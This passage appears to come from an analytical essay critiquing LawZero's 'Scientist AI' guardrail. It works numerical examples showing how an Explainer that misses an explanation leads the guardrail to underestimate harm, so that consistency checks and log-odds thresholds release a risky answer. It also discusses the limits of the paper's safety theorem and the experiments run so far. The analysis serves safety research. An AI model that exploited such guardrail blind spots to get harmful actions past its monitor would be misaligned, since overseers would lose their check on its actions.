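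Suppose the Explainer proposes "a matters" but never "b matters". The Predictor must then estimate the risk given that a matters, without being told whether b does too. The correct answer is 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.3. If the Predictor accounts only for the more common case, in which both causes matter, it gives 0.1 instead. Its estimate of the overall risk is then 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.083. If its direct answer to the original question is also 0.083, a consistency check won't detect the error.

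In LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues respond to worries about false explanations by arguing that the part of the system that generates explanations can be misleading or even self-serving, as long as a neutral estimator judges its output. They compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

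I don't think the comparison to a prover and verifier works as well when the Explainer misses an explanation. If a prover doesn't find a proof, the verifier doesn't accept the theorem, which is safe. But the guardrail may let an action through when the Explainer misses the explanation that implies harm.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that only trying every theory can guarantee finding all the good ones. They proposed giving the system every existing scientific theory to evaluate, so that it at least considers what scientists have already thought of. This should help in well-studied fields, but less so with explanations specific to one situation, such as why a particular AI agent has asked for access to a server.

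The other reply is to leave a safety margin. The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, and designers can lower the threshold to allow for errors. Suppose the risk is 5% if the system withholds its answer. Releasing it raises the risk to 21.7% by the correct estimate, but only to 7.1% by the collapsed sampler's. These are increases in log-odds of 1.66 and 0.38, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer if it used the correct estimate but release it if it used the sampler's. With a threshold below 0.38, it would withhold the answer in both cases, but it would also block every answer that really did raise the risk only from 5% to 7.1%.

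Bengio and colleagues also recommend withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. That works if the uncertainty shows up in the sampled hypotheses. The risk is 0.10 or less under every hypothesis from the collapsed sampler, so its output gives no sign that the true risk is 0.217.

According to the main safety theorem in the 2026 paper, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose many coordinated mistakes would allow serious harm. The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as an Explainer overlooking {a}.

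Assurance against such mistakes has to come from the separate argument that the Predictor will be accurate, which includes a proof that confident mistakes become rare as training continues. For example, an answer below 0.1 is a confident mistake when the posterior probability is above 0.2, so the collapsed sampler's 0.071 would count. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all the questions it will face, and a persistently missed explanation could prevent that. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the error that remains with limited computing power to future work.

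### Experiments by late 2026

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that the paper makes a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. These include inspecting the Explainer's output and checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. Simulated data would make the first test more informative, because researchers would know the true explanation and could count how often the Explainer left it out.

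In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental study, which found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had masked parts of their internal activity or added noise to it. The study didn't test an Explainer or a posterior sampler. The page omitted the July 2026 paper, so it may not list all of LawZero's work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that development is underway and that LawZero plans to test each component at increasing scales.
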